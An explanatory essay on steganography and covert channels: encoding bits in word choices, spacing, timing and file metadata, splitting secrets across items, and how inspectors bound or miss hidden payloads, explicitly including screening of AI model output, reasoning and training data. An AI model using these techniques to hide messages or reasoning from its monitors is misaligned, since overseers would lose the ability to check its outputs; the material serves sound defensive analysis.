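# Steganography and covert channels: why the apparent content of data does not bound what it carries

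## Hidden messages, covert channels and the inspector's problem

Steganography hides a message inside data that looks like something else, such as a letter, a photograph or a computer file. A covert channel passes information through a system feature that was not meant for communication, such as the moment at which a program runs. Anderson's *Stretching the Limits of Steganography* mentions an ancient example of steganography, the warning of Xerxes' intentions that reached the Greeks underneath the wax of a writing tablet.

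Hidden messages are a problem for anyone who must approve data before it passes from one party to another. A prison officer who reads letters and a laboratory that screens an AI model's output can both see what the data appears to be about, but they can infer little from that about what else it may carry.

### A message as a choice

The reason comes from *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) by Claude Shannon, the Bell Laboratories mathematician who founded information theory. Shannon set the meaning of messages aside as irrelevant to the engineering problem and focused on the fact that each message is "one selected from a set of possible messages". A receiver learns something only because the sender could have sent something else, and the more alternatives there were, the more the receiver learns.

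Shannon measured information with a logarithm. If a sender picks one of M equally likely messages, the choice carries log₂ M bits. A switch with two positions therefore stores one bit. Twenty switches have 2²⁰ joint positions, so they store 20 bits, which fits the intuition that twenty switches should hold twenty times as much as one.

A choice can carry information even if it has nothing to do with the subject of the message. Suppose a letter about the weather has 20 places where either of two words would serve equally well, such as "big" or "large", "begin" or "start". The writer can produce 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 different letters that all mean the same thing, and the choice among them carries 20 bits. If the writer and a friend have agreed that the first word of each pair stands for 0 and the second for 1, the friend can read those bits. Five bits are enough to number the alphabet (A is 00000,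 B is 00001 and so on), so the 20 bits can spell a four-letter word. To send "ROOF", the writer needs the sequence 10001 01110 01110 00101, so they use the second word at the first place, the first word at the next three places, the second word at the fifth, and so on.

A writer can hide a message in text without relying on pairs of synonyms. Anderson describes a program that computes one bit from each whole sentence, using a secret key and a scrambling function whose output looks random. The program beeps when the bit does not match the hidden message, which happens for about half the sentences, and the writer rewords the sentence until the beeping stops.

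Text offers many other choices of this kind. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) lists methods that use the spacing between words and lines, invisible characters, characters that look identical but have different computer codes, British or American spelling, the order of clauses, and paraphrase. By Anderson's account, Margaret Thatcher was angry about leaks of cabinet papers in the 1980s and had the government's word processors set up to vary the gaps between words in a pattern unique to each machine. A minister who leaked a page would then unknowingly send a hidden message pointing to that minister as the source.

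The same idea extends beyond text. The Information Hiding Patterns Project's *Glossary* describes the basic act of hiding as selecting one of several possible values. An internet packet, for instance, has a field that can hold any number from 0 to 255, which gives a sender up to eight bits per packet. The value may also be a count (a document of 100 letters or 101) or a position in time. Hopper, Langford and von Ahn point out in *Provably Secure Steganography* that the timing of emails might carry a message whatever the emails contain, so reading every word of them would not reveal it.

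### The prisoners' problem

In 1983, Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories, described what became the standard setting for the subject, in a problem that grew out of work on monitoring arms treaties. Two prisoners in separate cells want to plan an escape. They can communicate only by letters passed through the warden, who insists on being able to read them. In the retelling by Hopper and colleagues, the warden will put both prisoners in solitary confinement at the first sign of a code. The prisoners must therefore make their plans in letters that look innocent.

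The prisoner who writes the letter is the sender, the prisoner who receives it is the reader, and the warden is the inspector. The ordinary letter is the cover, and the hidden plan is the payload, measured in bits.

The prisoners would be rash to rely on the inspector not knowing their method. Anderson assumes, as is usual in cryptography, that the inspector knows it and that the prisoners' safety rests entirely on a key, a secret that they share and the inspector lacks. In the letter with 20 word choices, the key could be a list of 20 random bits that the prisoners memorised before their arrest. The sender reverses each payload bit where the key has a 1 and leaves the rest unchanged, so a payload that begins 1011, with a key that begins 0110, becomes 1101. The reader recovers the payload by reversing the same bits again. An inspector who knows about the word pairs but lacks the key can extract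 1101 and the rest of the sequence, but every possible payload would produce that same sequence under some key. If the prisoners use the key only once, the letter gives the inspector no evidence for "ROOF" over any other combination of four letters.

Yan and colleagues define a steganographic system as three procedures, which generate the key, embed the payload and extract the payload. The embedding procedure also takes into account the earlier messages between the two parties, because each new message has to fit the conversation so far.

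In Simmons's version, the warden might forge letters or alter genuine ones, so the prisoners insisted on authentication, meaning extra bits in each letter that let the reader tell it is genuine. His follow-up paper, *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, summarised his earlier result. If a letter has r bits of authentication, the prisoners can use l of them, where l is less than r, as a hidden channel, leaving r − l bits for authentication. The open text does not change. With 16 bits of authentication, a forger who guesses at random succeeds once in 65,536 attempts. If the prisoners use 10 of those bits for the hidden message, 6 remain and the forger succeeds once in 64. The hidden channel therefore weakens the protection against forgery, but the warden cannot easily observe this. Simmons added that, under reasonable conditions, detecting that the channel exists could be as hard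 as breaking the underlying cipher.

### Encryption, steganography, covert channels and side channels

Encryption hides the content of a message but not the fact that someone is sending it, which can be damaging by itself. Anderson gives the example of enciphered traffic between a soldier and a hostile government.

Steganography is communication "in a way that hides the existence of the communication", according to the security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A careful sender first encrypts the payload and then hides the result, as the prisoners did with their 20-bit key.

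A covert channel carries information through a feature not meant for communication. The term comes from Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), which is about how to stop a program from leaking its user's data. His example was a program's effect on the load of a shared computer. In NIST's definition, two parties cooperate to break a system's security policy without exceeding the access that either of them has. Each step is permitted, and it becomes a signal only because the parties have agreed on its meaning. *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) gives an example in which Alice telephones Bob at midnight and hangs up as soon as he answers, which they have agreed means that he should leave the front door open.

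Covert channels and steganography overlap. Hopper and colleagues treat the timing of emails as a possible medium for steganography, while a security engineer might well call it a covert channel. The label matters little to an inspector, because in both cases a sender chooses something that a reader can observe.

A side channel leaks information that nobody intended to send. AI chatbots, for example, usually send their answers over the internet in small pieces as the model produces them, and encryption hides the content of each piece but not its size or timing. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, recorded this encrypted traffic for 28 language models. They asked each model about the legality of money laundering in 100 different wordings, mixed these questions with 11,716 unrelated ones, and trained classifiers to tell the two groups apart using only packet sizes and timing. For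 17 of the models, they projected that an eavesdropper could find 5 to 20 percent of the money laundering conversations without a false alarm, even if other conversations were 10,000 times as common.

Microsoft's accompanying account, *Whisper Leak* (2025), reports that OpenAI, Mistral, Microsoft and xAI had already added protections. OpenAI attaches random text of varying length to each piece of the answer, which masks the length of the words. Microsoft considered the leak no longer a practical risk on its own Azure service, although McDonald and Bar Or found that none of the three defences they tested removed it completely.

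A side channel differs from a covert channel in intent. The users in this experiment did not choose the packet sizes to send a message. If someone had arranged the sizes to inform an accomplice on the same network, the leak would have been a covert channel, and the traffic could have looked the same.

### Entropy

The rule that M possibilities carry log₂ M bits holds when all of them are equally likely. Usually they are not, and for such cases Shannon defined entropy, the average number of bits needed to say which of several possible outcomes occurred. If the outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ, the entropy is

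H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ).

An outcome with probability p contributes log₂(1/p) bits when it happens, so rarer outcomes contribute more bits. The formula averages these amounts, weighting each by the probability of its outcome.

Each side of a fair coin has probability 1/2 and contributes one bit, so the entropy is 1 bit per toss. If a coin instead lands heads nine times in ten, heads is expected and contributes only log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.15 bits, while tails contributes log₂(10), or about 3.32 bits. The average, weighted by probability, is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bits per toss. By Shannon's theorems, a record of 1,000 tosses of this coin will compress to about 470 bits on average. A coin with two heads has an entropy of zero because the result of every toss is known in advance.

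Shannon showed that his formula is the only one, apart from the choice of unit, that meets three requirements. Entropy should change smoothly as the probabilities change, grow with the number of equally likely outcomes, and come out the same when one choice is split into successive stages. For example, a choice among three outcomes with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 has an entropy of about 1.46 bits. One can make the same choice by tossing a fair coin (1 bit) and, if it lands tails, choosing between the remaining two outcomes with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3 (0.92 bits, which counts half because this stage is needed only half the time). The total is again 1.46 bits. Because of the third requirement, an inspector can work through a letter word by word and add up the entropy of each choice, given the words before it.

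Shannon also estimated that the structure of ordinary English, considering only patterns of up to about eight letters, determines roughly half of what people write, and that they choose the other half freely. One of his methods was to delete letters from a passage and ask someone to restore them. If the person can do so with half the letters missing, at least half of the text is predictable.

The 20 word choices carry 20 bits if the sender uses both words of each pair equally often. But suppose innocent writers choose one word of each pair nine times in ten, as they might prefer "can" to "is able to". The choices in an innocent letter then have an entropy of only 20 × 0.47, or about 9.4 bits. Such a letter contains about two of the rarer words, whereas a sender who fills all 20 places with an encrypted payload will use about ten. Anderson warns that a sender who swaps "can" and "is able"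 must not change their frequencies so much that the inspector notices.

### Bits and meaning

A small payload can still be harmful, because the number of bits in a message does not limit what it means to the receiver. In *Recent Contributions to The Mathematical Theory of Communication*, an introduction to Shannon's theory, Warren Weaver (1949) warned readers not to confuse information in the technical sense with meaning. Information in this sense concerns what one could say more than what one does say. In his example, the sender has only two possible messages, the full text of the King James Bible and the word "Yes", so a single bit is enough to choose between them. The whole Bible can "arrive" in one bit because the receiver already knew that it was one of the two possibilities.

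Two accomplices can agree in advance that a comma after a letter's greeting means "go" and its absence means "wait". That one bit can set off a plan of any size, which they may have spent months preparing. The inspector sees only a punctuation mark and cannot recover the plan by studying the letter, because the plan is not in it.

The number of hidden bits limits how many alternatives the reader can tell apart, so one bit cannot distinguish three plans. A short payload also cannot deliver a long secret that the reader has no means of guessing. For example, sending a random 128-bit encryption key at 20 bits per letter takes seven letters. A cap on hidden bits therefore protects much better against the theft of a long secret than against a signal that the parties arranged in advance.

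### The inspector's question

The inspector must decide whether to certify that a piece of data carries nothing dangerous. The inspector cannot decide this by reading the data closely, because the million letters in the example all read alike.

The inspector starts with the wording of the certificate, because "there is no hidden message here" and "there are at most 20 hidden bits here" need different evidence. The inspector can then count the free choices in the data to get an upper limit on the payload. For a long text or a photograph, that limit may be far too high to be reassuring, so it helps to work out how much of it the most careful sender could use without leaving a trace, and what the intended reader would need to know to recover the payload. With those answers, the inspector can judge what a statistical test can find. If testing is not enough, the inspector can alter the data or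 restrict the sender's choices beforehand.

Data made by AI models goes through the same steps. The cover may be an answer, an image, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, or a set of examples for training another model. The inspector may not know whether there is a sender.

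## Choosing what a certificate should claim

An inspector who certifies that "this data is clean" could mean any of four things.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| This item has no payload. | How the item came to be made, and that nobody who made it was hiding a message |
| The process that made it could pass at most k bits about a given secret. | How the output of the process could vary as the secret varies |
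| No likely reader could recover a payload. | What keys, skills, computing power and other data the readers have |
| Whatever a reader recovered would do no harm. | What the secret is worth, to whom, and for how long |

One claim about a message can be true while another is false. Suppose the letter with 20 word choices spells "ROOF", but the friend has forgotten the key and nobody else knows it. It would be false to certify that the letter carries no payload, but true to certify that it could pass at most 20 bits through its word choices, or that no likely reader could recover the payload. Whether the word could do harm depends on what the prisoners have planned.

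A limit on how many bits data may carry has to be defined for a particular secret, because ordinary data carries plenty of information about its own subject. A letter about the weather, for example, should tell the reader something about the weather.

### Why one item cannot show that there is no payload

A second writer with no code and no accomplice, choosing between "big" and "large" on a whim, could happen to produce the same letter word for word. Only the first writer's letter would carry a payload, but no examination of the text could tell the two apart. The difference is in how each writer chose among the letters they could have sent, which the text does not record.

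An inspector may find a payload in a single item, for instance by extracting a readable message. Failing to find one proves much less, since the sender may have used a code or key the inspector didn't try. To certify that an item carries no payload, the inspector needs evidence about its origin.

For a computer system, that evidence is hard to get. In *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, Proctor and Neumann (1992) considered what it would take to rule out Trojan horses, programs with hidden code that could feed secrets into a covert channel. Trained people would have to check every program and every later change. The system could not have a compiler or any other tool that could create unreviewed code. Proctor and Neumann were unsure whether any such system existed, and thought one would probably run a single, modest-sized application.

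Clarkson and Schneider (2009) argue in *Hyperproperties* that secrecy is a property of a system, not of any one of its runs. They compare it to average response time, which depends on all of a system's responses, so a single slow response does not show that the system is slow on average.

### Noninterference

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defines what it means for one group of users to pass nothing to another. The first group does not interfere with the second if nothing it does with a certain set of commands affects what the second group can see.

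In the simplest case, the definition covers all the first group's commands. Take any sequence of commands w, delete every command that the first group gave, and call the result P(w). If see(u, w) is what user u sees after the sequence w, noninterference requires

see(u, w) = see(u, P(w))

for every sequence w and every user u in the second group.

*Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison et al., 2023) describes the same idea as a comparison of two runs that start from the same state except for the value of a secret. If an observer who is not allowed to know the secret cannot tell the runs apart, no information about it has reached that observer.

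For example, a hospital program writes appointment letters, which an outside company prints. The program can read each patient's test result, but the company must not learn it. An inspector runs the program twice for the same patient and the same appointment, changing only the test result:

- With a negative result, the letter ends "We look forward to seeing you on Tuesday."
- With a positive result, it ends "We look forward to seeing you Tuesday."

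Each letter looks ordinary by itself, but comparing the letters shows that the program reveals the test result to anyone at the company who knows about the missing "on".

Two runs like these are enough to refute noninterference. *Hypercontracts* (2021) illustrates this with a small digital system. To establish noninterference, the inspector must show that changing the secret never changes the visible output, whatever the other inputs are, so one matching pair proves little. The inspector must also count as output everything the company can observe, including when each letter arrives.

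If the program makes random choices, two runs may differ by chance, so the inspector has to compare the probabilities of the outputs, not just which outputs are possible. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a specification that lets a program output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. The specification passes a check of possible outputs, because these are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, but a program that always outputs the secret bit also meets it. An inspector who approves a design therefore still has to check the program built from it.

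Noninterference also doesn't cover what people can infer from information they are allowed to have, a problem that Goguen and Meseguer explicitly set aside. If the printing company is allowed to see that a letter comes from a cancer clinic, it can infer that the recipient may have cancer.

### Lampson's confinement problem

Lampson wanted customers to be able to give confidential data to a borrowed program, which he called a service, without trusting its owner. The confinement problem is how to stop the service from passing that data to its owner. If the service did its job badly, the customer would see wrong results, but a leak generally leaves no sign.

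A service that remembers data between uses could wait until its owner next runs it and then hand the data over. Lampson therefore required a confined program to have no memory from one use to the next. He listed six other ways to leak:

1. The service writes the data to a permanent file in its owner's directory.
2. It creates a temporary file and gives the owner access. The owner checks often enough to read the file before it disappears.
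3. It sends a message to another program that the owner controls.
4. It encodes the data in the bill, which the owner has to see. Restricting the form of the bill can reduce this leak to a few bits or tens of bits.
5. It opens a file, or leaves it closed, while the owner's program tries to open the same file. If the system does not allow both at once, the owner's program learns one bit from whether it succeeds. Two more files let the programs signal when a bit is ready and when it has arrived.
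6. It varies how heavily it uses the computer, and another program measures the effect on performance. This channel is noisy, but with a suitable code the data will get through reliably however small the effect is, as long as it is not zero.

Lampson sorted these leaks into three kinds of channel. Storage channels use something that the service can write and an outside program can read, as in examples 1, 2, 3 and 5. Legitimate channels, such as the bill, are meant to carry information, but the service can hide extra information in them. He used the term "covert channels" only for channels like the one in example 6. Millen explains in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis* that engineers now count storage channels as covert channels too, and treat the misuse of legitimate channels as information hiding.

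The simplest way to confine a service is to forbid it to call any other program, but then the service could not ask the operating system to open a file. Lampson instead let the service call programs the customer trusts, and untrusted programs if they were confined in the same way. The customer has to trust the operating system, which must block the leaks. Lampson thought the operating system could block storage channels by fairly straightforward means. In example 5, it could give the service a private copy of the file as soon as someone else tried to write to the original.

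For the other channels he set two conditions:

- **Masking:** the customer determines everything that the service puts into legitimate and covert channels. For instance, the customer could calculate the bill from published prices, and the service could refuse the job if it did not accept the amount.
- **Enforcement:** the operating system makes the service's effect on covert channels match what the customer specified. It might slow the service down or add unnecessary disk operations.

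If the customer fixes the bill and the timing without regard to the confidential data, changing the data cannot change the bill or the timing. Masking and enforcement therefore achieve what Goguen and Meseguer later defined as noninterference, at least for the channels the customer knows about.

Lampson saw that blocking every channel would require listing them all first. He called their number "surprisingly large, but certainly not infinite", and doubted there was any rigorous way to find them all in a system of even moderate complexity. His examples covered the full range he could think of. Since enforcement could also take substantial resources, he suggested a less demanding option for customers who can accept some leakage. They could limit the capacity of the covert channels, meaning the highest rate at which the channels can carry information reliably over a long run.

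### What a security proof can miss

Millen learned about covert channels at a meeting at MITRE, a US research organisation that was developing a secure operating system kernel. Millen had just proved mathematically that the kernel satisfied the Bell-LaPadula model, a set of rules about which programs may read and write which data. Lee Schiller, the kernel's designer, then explained that a program with access to secrets could signal to one without access by using up the disk quota, which the second program could detect.

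The proof was about access to data, and this signal did not require the second program to read anything forbidden. Comparing two runs would expose the leak only if the mathematical model of the system included the disk quota, which would be full in one run and not in the other.

Modern proofs cover far more, but still only what their models include. Researchers have proved that seL4, a small operating system kernel, has no storage channels, but Buckley and colleagues explain that the proof does not cover timing. A program can fill the processor's cache, a small and fast memory, with its own data, wait while another program runs, and then time its own reads of that data. Slow reads show which parts of the cache the other program used.

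Trustworthy Systems' project page, *Time Protection*, describes timing channels as the last fundamentally unsolved security problem in operating systems. Work on a proof for seL4 continues. In *Where are we with Time Protection?*, Sison (2026) reported that the original approach had caused more than 685 breakages in the existing proofs, on top of those the team had already fixed. Even a complete proof of this kind would not cover physical signals such as temperature and power use, which Buckley and colleagues left out of scope.

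### Harmless parts that carry a secret together

An inspector can correctly clear every item and still let a secret through. Suppose a sender wants to pass on a secret bit s. The sender tosses a fair coin to get a random bit r, then puts r in one file and s XOR r in another. XOR gives 0 if two bits are the same and 1 if they differ.

| Secret s | First file: r | Second file: s XOR r |
|---|---|---|
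| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Whatever the secret s is, each file is equally likely to contain 0 or 1, so neither file alone carries any information about s. A reader with both files can recover s by comparing the bits, which match if s is 0 and differ if s is 1. The inspector can find this leak by treating the two files as a single output, because changing s changes which pairs can occur.

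Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979) shows how to split a secret so that any k pieces reveal it but any k − 1 reveal nothing. With k = 2, the secret is the height at which a randomly chosen line crosses the vertical axis, and each piece is another point on the line. Two points determine the line and therefore the secret. A single point can be joined by a line to every possible height, so one piece leaves all secrets equally likely (Shamir used arithmetic modulo a prime number to make this exact). For larger k, he replaced the line with a curve that takes k points to determine. With k = 10, a sender could spread a secret over ten letters, and an inspector who read nine of them would learn nothing about it.

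Analysts of covert channels face the same difficulty. Browne (1994), in *An Entropy Conservation Law for Testing the Completeness of Covert Channel Analysis*, constructed a system with two secret input bits and three public output bits. Anyone who watches only one or two of the outputs sees every combination equally often, whatever the inputs are, so each of these channels has zero capacity. All three outputs together have a capacity above zero, because the inputs affect how often the number of 1s is odd. Browne's probabilities work out as follows:

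| Secret inputs | Chance of an odd number of 1s |
|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 79% |
| 0, 1 | 28% |
| 1, 0 | 75% |
| 1, 1 | 88% |

If the inputs stay the same for long enough, an observer can count the outputs and work out what they are.

Browne imagined two analysts studying this system. One makes a long list of channels but never looks at the second output. The other makes a much shorter list that covers all three outputs. Every channel on both lists has zero capacity, but only the short list covers enough of the system to account for the leak.

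Browne also proved that, for any number of outputs, there is a system that leaks nothing until an observer sees all of them. The combined leak in this construction is small and seems to shrink as the system grows, which Browne suspected was true more generally. This gives little assurance against a deliberate sender, because Shamir's method lets a reader with enough pieces recover the whole secret.

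The inspector therefore has to consider everything the same reader might collect, including items from earlier occasions. Clarkson and Schneider's corresponding rule is that a system that stores a secret in k pieces must never output all k of them, even over several runs.

### Limits, readers and harm

If some leakage is acceptable, the certificate has to state how much. The US Defense Department's 1985 security criteria, known as the Orange Book, limited the rate of leakage. According to Proctor and Neumann, systems in class B2 could not have storage channels faster than one bit per second, and no class had to be free of covert channels. Millen observed that a system's most valuable secret may be a 512-bit encryption key. At one bit per second, that key would leak in under nine minutes.

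Even a channel with a capacity of zero can leak a short message. In *Covert Channels*, Moskowitz and Kang (1994) describe a channel in which the first bit takes one unit of time to send, the second takes two, the third four, and so on. Its capacity is zero because the average rate falls towards zero as more bits are sent, but a sender can pass four bits without error in 15 units of time. They proposed adding a "small message criterion", which specifies how long a message a system may leak, how quickly and how accurately. For a short secret, an inspector needs a limit on the total number of bits that can leak.

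A claim about readers depends on what they know and what else they can obtain. Someone who holds nine of ten pieces of a split secret cannot recover any of it, however much computing power they have, but the tenth piece gives them all of it. A certificate that was true when the inspector signed it may therefore become false within a week.

To certify that a leak would do no harm, the inspector needs to know how the secret could be used. Proctor and Neumann accepted that a covert channel adds no risk if every user already has clearance for all the data. A slow leak may also be tolerable if the secret soon loses its value, as some military information does. At a millionth of a bit per second, a spy would wait almost twelve days for the answer to a yes-or-no question. But if that answer could still compromise the system by then, the low rate has only delayed the damage. Proctor and Neumann thought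 that low rates rarely justified tolerating a covert channel, and that most installations should avoid them completely.

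## Counting how much the data could carry

Before certifying that data could pass at most k bits, an inspector has to find k by listing everything the sender could have done differently without spoiling the data for its ordinary purpose, working out how many bits each choice can carry, and adding them up.

The list should cover delivery as well as content. Suppose the letter about the weather is now a file attached to an email, and gives the temperature in ten towns to a tenth of a degree. The 20 word pairs are then only one of several choices:

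| Choice | Options | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| One word from each of 20 pairs | 2²⁰ | 20.0 |
| Order of the ten towns | 10 × 9 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 | 21.8 |
| One space or two after each of 30 sentences | 2³⁰ | 30.0 |
| Last digit of each temperature | 10¹⁰ | 33.2 |
| Creation time recorded in the file, to the second, within one hour | 3,600 | 11.8 |
| Minute of sending, within one day | 1,440 | 10.5 |
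| Total | | 127.3 |

The letter that seemed to hold 20 bits can hold about 127, almost enough for a 128-bit encryption key.

The sender can also send nothing, which barely changes this total because it adds only one possibility to 2¹²⁷ others. But a sender whose daily letter was fixed in every detail could still pass up to one bit a day by choosing whether to send it.

Each figure in the table is the logarithm of the number of options, which is the most information a sender could encode in that choice. A sender whose letters must look ordinary can encode only as much as the entropy of the choices ordinary writers make. For the word pairs, that entropy is 9.4 bits in total if ordinary writers prefer one word of each pair nine times in ten.

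Choices may also depend on each other. If a letter has 20 words with both a British and an American spelling, an ordinary writer who uses the British spelling for the first will use it for the rest, so the 20 words together carry about one bit. An inspector who isn't sure whether choices are linked can safely count them as separate, because links only lower the total.

### A photograph, a page of text and a pair of delays

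A 12-megapixel colour photograph has 12 million dots, each with three numbers from 0 to 255 for its red, green and blue. Changing the lowest bit of one of these numbers shifts it by one, for example from 200 to 201, which nobody will see. The photograph has 36 million of these numbers, so their lowest bits can carry 36 million bits, or 4.5 megabytes, enough for about 750,000 words of plain text.

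The inspector has to count the choices in the file that the reader will receive. Many cameras and websites compress photographs in the JPEG format, which does not store each colour value exactly, so a payload in the lowest bits of those values would not survive. The sender would have to hide it in the compressed data instead. The contents of a 3-megabyte compressed file cannot carry more than 3 megabytes.

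Text holds much less than the photograph. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose a writer has an average of 3 bits of choice per token, equivalent to choosing among eight equally good options. A text of 500 tokens, roughly a page, can then carry 1,500 bits. This is one 24,000th as much as the photograph, but still enough for five 256-bit encryption keys. The total is proportional to the assumed 3 bits, and even at 1 bit per token the page could carry one key.

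An inspector measures how much a timing channel could carry in bits per second. Suppose a program sends a stream of harmless messages and can wait either one or two seconds before each. If it uses both delays equally often, it passes one bit every 1.5 seconds on average, or about 0.67 bits per second.

The program can do slightly better by using the short delay more often. To find the limit, let N(t) be the number of different patterns of delays that last exactly t seconds. A pattern starts either with a one-second delay, which leaves t − 1 seconds to fill, or with a two-second delay, which leaves t − 2. Therefore

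N(t) = N(t − 1) + N(t − 2).

The counts run 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, reaching 89 for ten-second patterns. Choosing one of 89 patterns conveys log₂ 89, or about 6.5 bits. Over longer periods, each extra second multiplies the number of patterns by about 1.618, so the rate approaches log₂ 1.618, or about 0.694 bits per second. In an hour, the program can pass about 2,500 bits, more than the page of text.

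### Mutual information and capacity

These counts assume that the reader sees exactly what the sender chose. If something disturbs the signal on the way, less gets through, and Shannon's theory has a measure for how much. Let X be the sender's choice and Y what the reader observes. Before observing anything, the reader's uncertainty about X is its entropy, H(X). The average uncertainty that remains afterwards is written H(X | Y). The difference is the mutual information:

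I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y).

The mutual information equals H(X) when Y leaves the reader with no uncertainty about X, and it is zero when Y is independent of X.

Suppose the sender picks 0 or 1 with equal probability and noise reverses one bit in ten. A reader who sees a 1 is 90 percent sure that the sender chose 1. That leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, the same as for a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, so each transmitted bit conveys 0.53 bits of information.

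The sender cannot control the noise but can decide how often to use each signal. The capacity of the channel is the highest mutual information the sender can achieve in this way. If the signals take different amounts of time, Moskowitz and Kang explain, one divides by the average time per signal, E(T), before looking for the maximum:

C = max I(X; Y) / E(T).

The program with two delays reaches its maximum rate, again 0.694 bits per second, when it uses the short delay about 62 percent of the time.

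In *Covert Channel Capacity* (1987), Millen showed how to treat a whole computer system as a communication channel. The input is everything the sender does between two of the reader's observations, the output is what the reader sees next, and all other users' activity is noise. Millen proved that if the sender acts independently of the other users and does not interfere with the reader in Goguen and Meseguer's sense, the mutual information between input and output is zero.

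The reverse does not hold. Millen's example is a machine with two states, like a switch, which any of three users can flip. The sender flips it or leaves it alone, and the reader then looks at it. What the reader learns depends on the flips by everyone except the sender:

- If the reader knows whether their number is odd or even, the switch reveals whether the sender made an odd or even number of flips, which is one bit.
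- If odd and even are equally likely and the reader does not know which occurred, the position of the switch reveals nothing about the sender, and the capacity is zero.
- If the number is even nine times in ten, the capacity is 1 − 0.47, or 0.53 bits per observation.

The sender interferes with the reader in all three cases, because a flip always changes what the reader sees. Millen called noninterference pessimistic because it allows for the worst case, in which the reader knows or controls what the other users do.

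An inspector who needs an upper limit should also assume the worst. The third user might be an accomplice, in which case a channel that seemed to have no capacity carries a full bit each time. *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993), a companion to the Orange Book, requires the analyst to calculate as if only the sender and the reader were using the system. Other programs can reduce a channel's rate by up to about 75 percent, but they may not be running when the sender needs the channel.

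Entropy is also safer to add up than mutual information. When a sender splits a secret bit between two files with XOR, each file alone has zero mutual information with the secret. An inspector who added up the mutual information for each file would conclude that nothing leaks. Each file has one bit of entropy, so adding entropies gives two bits, which is a safe overestimate of the one bit that leaks.

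### Measuring a channel in a working system

Gligor works through a channel in Secure Xenix, a version of the Unix operating system. The system kept a table of files in use, with a limited number of places. To signal 1, the sender filled the table, and to signal 0, the sender left a place free. The reader then tried to open a file and saw whether the attempt failed. The time needed for each signal depended on how the previous one had left the table. Gligor's measurements give these times:

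| Previous signal | Next signal | Time in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (table full) | 1 | 18.0 |
| 1 (table full) | 0 | 18.4 |
| 0 (place free) | 0 | 18.2 |
| 0 (place free) | 1 | 30.0 |

If the four cases are equally common, a bit takes 21.15 milliseconds on average, which makes 47.28 bits per second. To find the maximum, Gligor uses a method that Millen published in 1989. It counts patterns in the same way as for the two delays, but keeps separate counts for patterns that start with a full table and with a free place:

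N_full(t) = N_full(t − 18.0) + N_free(t − 18.4)

N_free(t) = N_free(t − 18.2) + N_full(t − 30.0)

Both counts grow at the same rate in the long run. The logarithm of that rate gives a capacity of 47.63 bits per second, enough to leak a 256-bit key in less than six seconds.

The simple average came close here because the four times are similar. Gligor warns that it can fall well short of the maximum when some signals take much longer than others, for instance after an engineer has added delays to slow the channel. Such calculations are easy to get wrong. For a second, much slower channel, Gligor gives 0.572 bits per second by the simple average and 0.512 by Millen's method. At least one of these figures is wrong, because Millen's method is meant to give the maximum, which cannot be lower than a rate the sender can reach.

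### The Orange Book's thresholds

The Orange Book was less strict about such rates than Proctor and Neumann's account suggests. Its section *A Guideline on Covert Channels* gives three thresholds, as advice to developers:

- A rate above 100 bits per second is "high". Many computer terminals ran at about that speed, and it seemed wrong to call a system secure if it could leak data as fast as a terminal normally displayed it.
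- A rate below 1 bit per second is acceptable in most settings, because slowing such channels further could be very costly.
- If a channel may exceed 0.1 bits per second, the system should be able to record its use, wherever possible.

The guideline allows some systems to keep channels of 1 bit per second or more, because removing them all would make the system too slow. It relies on administrators to use the records to spot serious leaks and deal with them. But Gligor points out that the Orange Book required only that systems be able to keep such records, not that anyone actually keep them. Developers of class B2 systems had to search for storage channels, but they did not have to search for timing channels until the next class, B3.

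Even at the lowest threshold, 0.1 bits per second, a channel can leak a 256-bit key in about 43 minutes. In a day, it can pass 8,640 bits, enough for 33 such keys.

Gligor found little justification for the thresholds of 0.1 and 1 bit per second, and argued that the right limit depends on the secret. One example is a collection of 10,000 satellite images of crops, each about 2.1 million bits. A channel of 10,000 bits per second would take around 200 seconds to leak one image. In an hour it would leak less than 0.2 percent of the collection, and an administrator would probably notice. Gligor considered this threat negligible.

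The other example is a 64-bit encryption key that stays in use for eight hours. A channel of 0.1 bits per second would leak it in under 11 minutes, so Gligor suggested a limit of 0.002 bits per second, at which the key would expire before it fully leaked. The tolerable rate for the images is therefore five million times that for the key.

Limiting the rate of each channel does not limit the total rate. Gligor notes that the rates of channels running in parallel add up, but that the Orange Book did not require developers to consider this. Fifteen channels of 0.09 bits per second are each below the lowest threshold, but together they carry 1.35 bits per second.

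### Short messages and zero capacity

Capacity is a rate measured over unlimited time, so it can be a poor guide to whether a short message can get through. In Moskowitz and Kang's zero-capacity channel, each bit takes twice as long as the one before, so the first n bits take 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ − 1 clock ticks. The average rate, n / (2ⁿ − 1) bits per tick, falls towards zero as n grows, but the first four bits still arrive in 15 ticks.

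How much this matters depends on the length of the secret. If a tick is one millisecond, the 20 bits that spell "ROOF" take about 17 minutes, while 40 bits take almost 35 years. Two prisoners planning an escape could use the channel for very short messages, but it is far too slow for stealing a 256-bit key.

Moskowitz and Kang also describe a channel that carries 100 bits perfectly in its first tick and only noise after that. Its capacity is zero too. If the secret were a 128-bit key, the reader would get 100 bits at once and could find the other 28 by trying about 268 million combinations, which is easy for a computer.

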